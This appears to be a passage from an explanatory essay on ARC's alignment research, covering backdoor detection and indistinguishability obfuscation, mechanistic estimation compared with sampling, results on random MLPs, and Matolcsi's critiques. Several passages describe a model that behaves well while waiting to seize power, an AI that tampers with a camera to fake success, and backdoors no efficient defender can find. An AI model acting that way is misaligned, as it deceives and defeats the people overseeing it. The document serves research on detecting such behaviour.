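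*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) made the connection to cryptography precise. A backdoor is a change to a model that makes it behave differently on inputs with a secret trigger. The paper defined a game in four steps.

1. An attacker chooses a function with yes-or-no answers and a distribution of inputs.
2. A random draw from that distribution picks one input as the trigger.
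3. The attacker produces a second function that gives a different answer on the trigger but agrees with the original on all but a tiny fraction of inputs.
4. A defender receives either the original function and a random input, or the altered function and the trigger, and has to work out which.

The trigger must be random, because an attacker who could choose it could too easily hide a backdoor. The defender can read the function's full description but also needs to see a particular input. Earlier work by Goldwasser and colleagues showed that an attacker can make a backdoored model impossible to recognise in practice when the defender has only the model.

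A defender with unlimited computing time can use the function's outputs on other inputs to predict the original function's output on the input being checked. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and takes a majority vote. If the vote disagrees with the function's actual output, the input is probably the trigger. This works as long as the two functions differ rarely enough, with a threshold that depends on how flexible the class of functions is.

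Whether a defender with realistic computing time can succeed depends on the class of functions. Small decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of simple tests, are easy to defend when all inputs are equally likely, but general circuits of polynomial size are not, under certain cryptographic assumptions. The proof uses indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of rewriting programs so that nobody can feasibly tell which of two equally large programs with the same behaviour was the original. The function's description still contains evidence of the backdoor, but no efficient defender can reliably use it.

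This comes close to condition 4 of an obfuscated argument, under which neither the author nor an equally able critic can locate the flaw. Here, however, the attacker knows the trigger, so a defender who had watched the attacker at work would know it too. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) accepts that analysing a finished network's weights could be hopeless if someone had adversarially obfuscated them. ARC therefore wants to monitor training, as such a defender would, and record each new structure as it forms. Irving made a similar assumption about prover-estimator debate, where Bob must know what Alice knows.

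### Matching the accuracy of sampling

By 2025, ARC had stopped working directly on the conjecture and reorganised its research around a goal that is easier to test. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) introduced the matching sampling principle. The usual way to estimate a network's average output is to run it on many random inputs. ARC believes that for every type of network, some algorithm can do at least as well by studying how the network works, if it is given a good enough explanation.

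- The explanation is at most about as large as the network.
- The algorithm takes no longer than running the network on 1/ε² random inputs, where ε sets how accurate the estimate should be.
- Its squared error is no larger than one would expect from averaging that many random outputs.
- The algorithm is "mechanistic."

ARC has no formal definition of the last requirement, but it means roughly what "deductive" meant for heuristic estimators. Suppose the explanation suggests that a network's average output is 0, and the algorithm then runs the network on 100 of the 2ⁿ possible inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would give an estimate of 1, but a mechanistic algorithm returns 100/2ⁿ unless it has an explanation of why the output is always 1.

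Even such a cautious algorithm could compete with sampling. Suppose a circuit with 100 input bits outputs 1 on 49% of its inputs, when a simple heuristic argument predicts 50%. About 10,000 samples would reveal the difference. For a mechanistic algorithm to match this, the explanation has to identify the cause. Several gates might share an input, as in ARC's earlier example. Or perhaps only the first ten bits affect the output, and the circuit happens to output 1 on 502 of their 1,024 combinations instead of the expected 512 or so. A difference that small could easily be chance, so the explanation only has to identify which ten bits matter. The algorithm can then run all 1,024 cases.

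The principle as first stated allowed an explanation to simply contain the answer. ARC therefore gives the network a second input, the context, and asks the algorithm to estimate the average output for a context chosen at random. An explanation can't list the answers for every context, so it has to describe something general about the network.

ARC also has a version that requires a way to find the explanation. For every training method, there should be an explaining method that observes the training and builds the explanation in about the same amount of time. Using both would take roughly twice the compute of training alone. This version goes well beyond the no-coincidence conjecture, which leaves open how anyone would find the advice.

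The algorithm doesn't have to be able to verify the explanation. ARC's reason is that training might try many sets of weights and keep one that behaves oddly by chance. An explainer with access to the training process could report this but couldn't give a short proof of it, so the algorithm would have to accept the report without proof. ARC estimates that requiring verifiable explanations could multiply the running time by the size of the network, which would be far too slow for a network with a trillion parameters. In practice, then, protection against misleading explanations comes from controlling how they are produced. A developer who received an explanation from an untrusted AI system would not have that protection.

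Explanations are still attractive mainly because they could help estimate the probability of rare disasters. Suppose a network's output is catastrophic exactly when it meets three conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. If an explanation shows that the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Seeing a single case would take about 10¹⁸ random inputs, but about three million are enough to estimate the three probabilities separately.

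### Results for random networks

ARC has reached its goal for one kind of network. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied multilayer perceptrons, simple networks made of successive layers of neurons. They set the weights at random, as developers do before training, and estimated the average output over random inputs without running the network.

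Their method starts with the bell-curve distribution of the inputs and works out how each layer changes it. It tracks the average of each neuron's activity and how pairs of neurons vary together. Versions that use more computation also track how larger groups vary together, which captures how far the activity departs from a bell curve. For networks of a fixed depth, Wu and colleagues proved that the best version needs less computation than sampling, by a factor proportional to the width (the number of neurons in each layer). They assumed that the required accuracy is high enough and that each neuron applies a polynomial function.

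The experiments used a more common function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. In networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the best versions beat sampling across computing budgets that varied by a factor of about ten million. In some cases they reached the same accuracy with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* notes that they often took longer to run than sampling, because nobody had optimised the code for the hardware.

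The advantage was larger for rare events. Sampling a million inputs gives almost no information about an event with a probability of one in 100 million. With a similar amount of arithmetic, the new method sometimes came within 30% of the true probability for events that rare relative to the number of samples. The researchers also used their estimates to train one small network to imitate another, but this worked no better than ordinary training.

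These results show that a mechanistic estimate can beat sampling, which was far from obvious. But a network with random weights has no learned structure, so the method needs no advice, and the results provide little evidence about whether the right advice exists for a trained network. In a trained network, one link among many neurons can matter a great deal, and a method that tracks only small groups of neurons would miss it. ARC compares its result to the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step would be a way to update the advice each time training changes the weights.

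ARC has made some progress on networks with two layers of weights in which only the second layer is trained. It has also considered what advice might look like in general. AlphaZero learned to play board games without any training data, so the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed together determine its weights. This description is very short, but using it means repeating the whole training run. ARC suggests that good advice might combine the short description with progressively longer ones that take less time to run. In the same overview, ARC admits that it doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag."

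### What needs explaining

David Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left after becoming very sceptical of its plan. ARC recommends his 2025 posts about the plan, *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda*.

Matolcsi's main worry is that some of a network's behaviour has no explanation inside the network. GPT-2, an early language model, follows "Barack" with "Obama" because people wrote the name that way. A full explanation would involve the 2008 election and the events that led to it, so ARC has to treat this as a brute fact about the training data. But a developer could then also call it a brute fact about the training data that a model behaves well whenever asked to. The model might be behaving well only because it is waiting for a chance to seize power, which is what ARC wants its explanations to reveal. Matolcsi saw no principled way to separate the two cases.

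Explaining too much would also be a problem. A model might encode the facts that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity accounts for both. Including gravity would make an explanation of the model better by most standards, but a search that rewarded such discoveries could exhaust its budget on physics that the model never used, and never reach the part about deception. ARC hoped to give the search a fixed budget and a measure of which facts matter most, but Matolcsi knew of no good plan for constructing that measure.

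Other explanations depend on somebody's goals. People expect to find food in a shop because the staff are competent and it is their job to stock the shelves. Similarly, a security camera could always show a diamond in its vault because a competent AI system has the goal of making the camera show it. This explanation fits equally well whether the system protects the diamond or tampers with the camera.

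Matolcsi also doubted the no-coincidence principle. The Hadamard conjecture states that for every multiple of four, there is a square grid of that size, filled with +1s and −1s, in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Mathematicians overwhelmingly believe it, but ARC's researchers couldn't find a simple reason why it would be true. ARC is therefore more or less committed to thinking that the conjecture is either false or has a simple explanation nobody has found.

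In 2026, a researcher who had returned to ARC commented on the post that the organisation now had much clearer answers. ARC used to think it might have to treat some logical facts as brute facts, such as a queen in chess being worth nine pawns. This was worrying because one might then treat the model's honesty as a brute fact too. ARC now aims to explain everything that follows from computation alone, and to accept brute facts only from data about the outside world. For example, one should be able to work out from a chess model's weights how much losing its queen lowers its chance of winning against a given opponent, more accurately than by playing out a comparable number of games.

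The reply also drops the idea of deciding which facts deserve an explanation. A network with a trillion parameters would get one explanation of about the same size, covering the structure the network learned in training. The estimating algorithm would compute the remaining unstructured details, and would get more of them right the longer it ran. ARC would look for the simplest facts about the data that account for the model's performance. "Obama" following "Barack" is a simple fact, whereas "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself, so ARC would have no reason to adopt it as a starting assumption.

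This is a better answer than ARC had in 2025, because it gives a reason for treating the two facts differently. ARC's overview adds another reason, which is that training may have shaped the model's weights to fool people, but nothing has shaped the world's data that way unless someone has tampered with it. ARC hasn't tested the distinction on a trained network, and the distinction makes the task harder, since ARC can no longer set aside an awkward behaviour as a brute fact. The reply acknowledges that this makes the plan look much more ambitious. It also concedes Matolcsi's point about goals in the case where an AI system builds another system to do its work, since explaining the first doesn't guarantee that the second is safe.

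Christiano (2026), in *Returning to ARC*, divides the plan into two bets. The first is that all computational phenomena have good explanations, which he thinks very likely. The second is that finding an explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon, which he gives less than a 50% chance. Mathematicians have usually been able to explain the patterns they discovered by hand, but gradient descent, the standard training method, now finds far more complicated ones. Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete. If the plan fails, he thinks there is a significant chance of finding out within six to twelve months. Matolcsi put the plan's chance of success at roughly zero.
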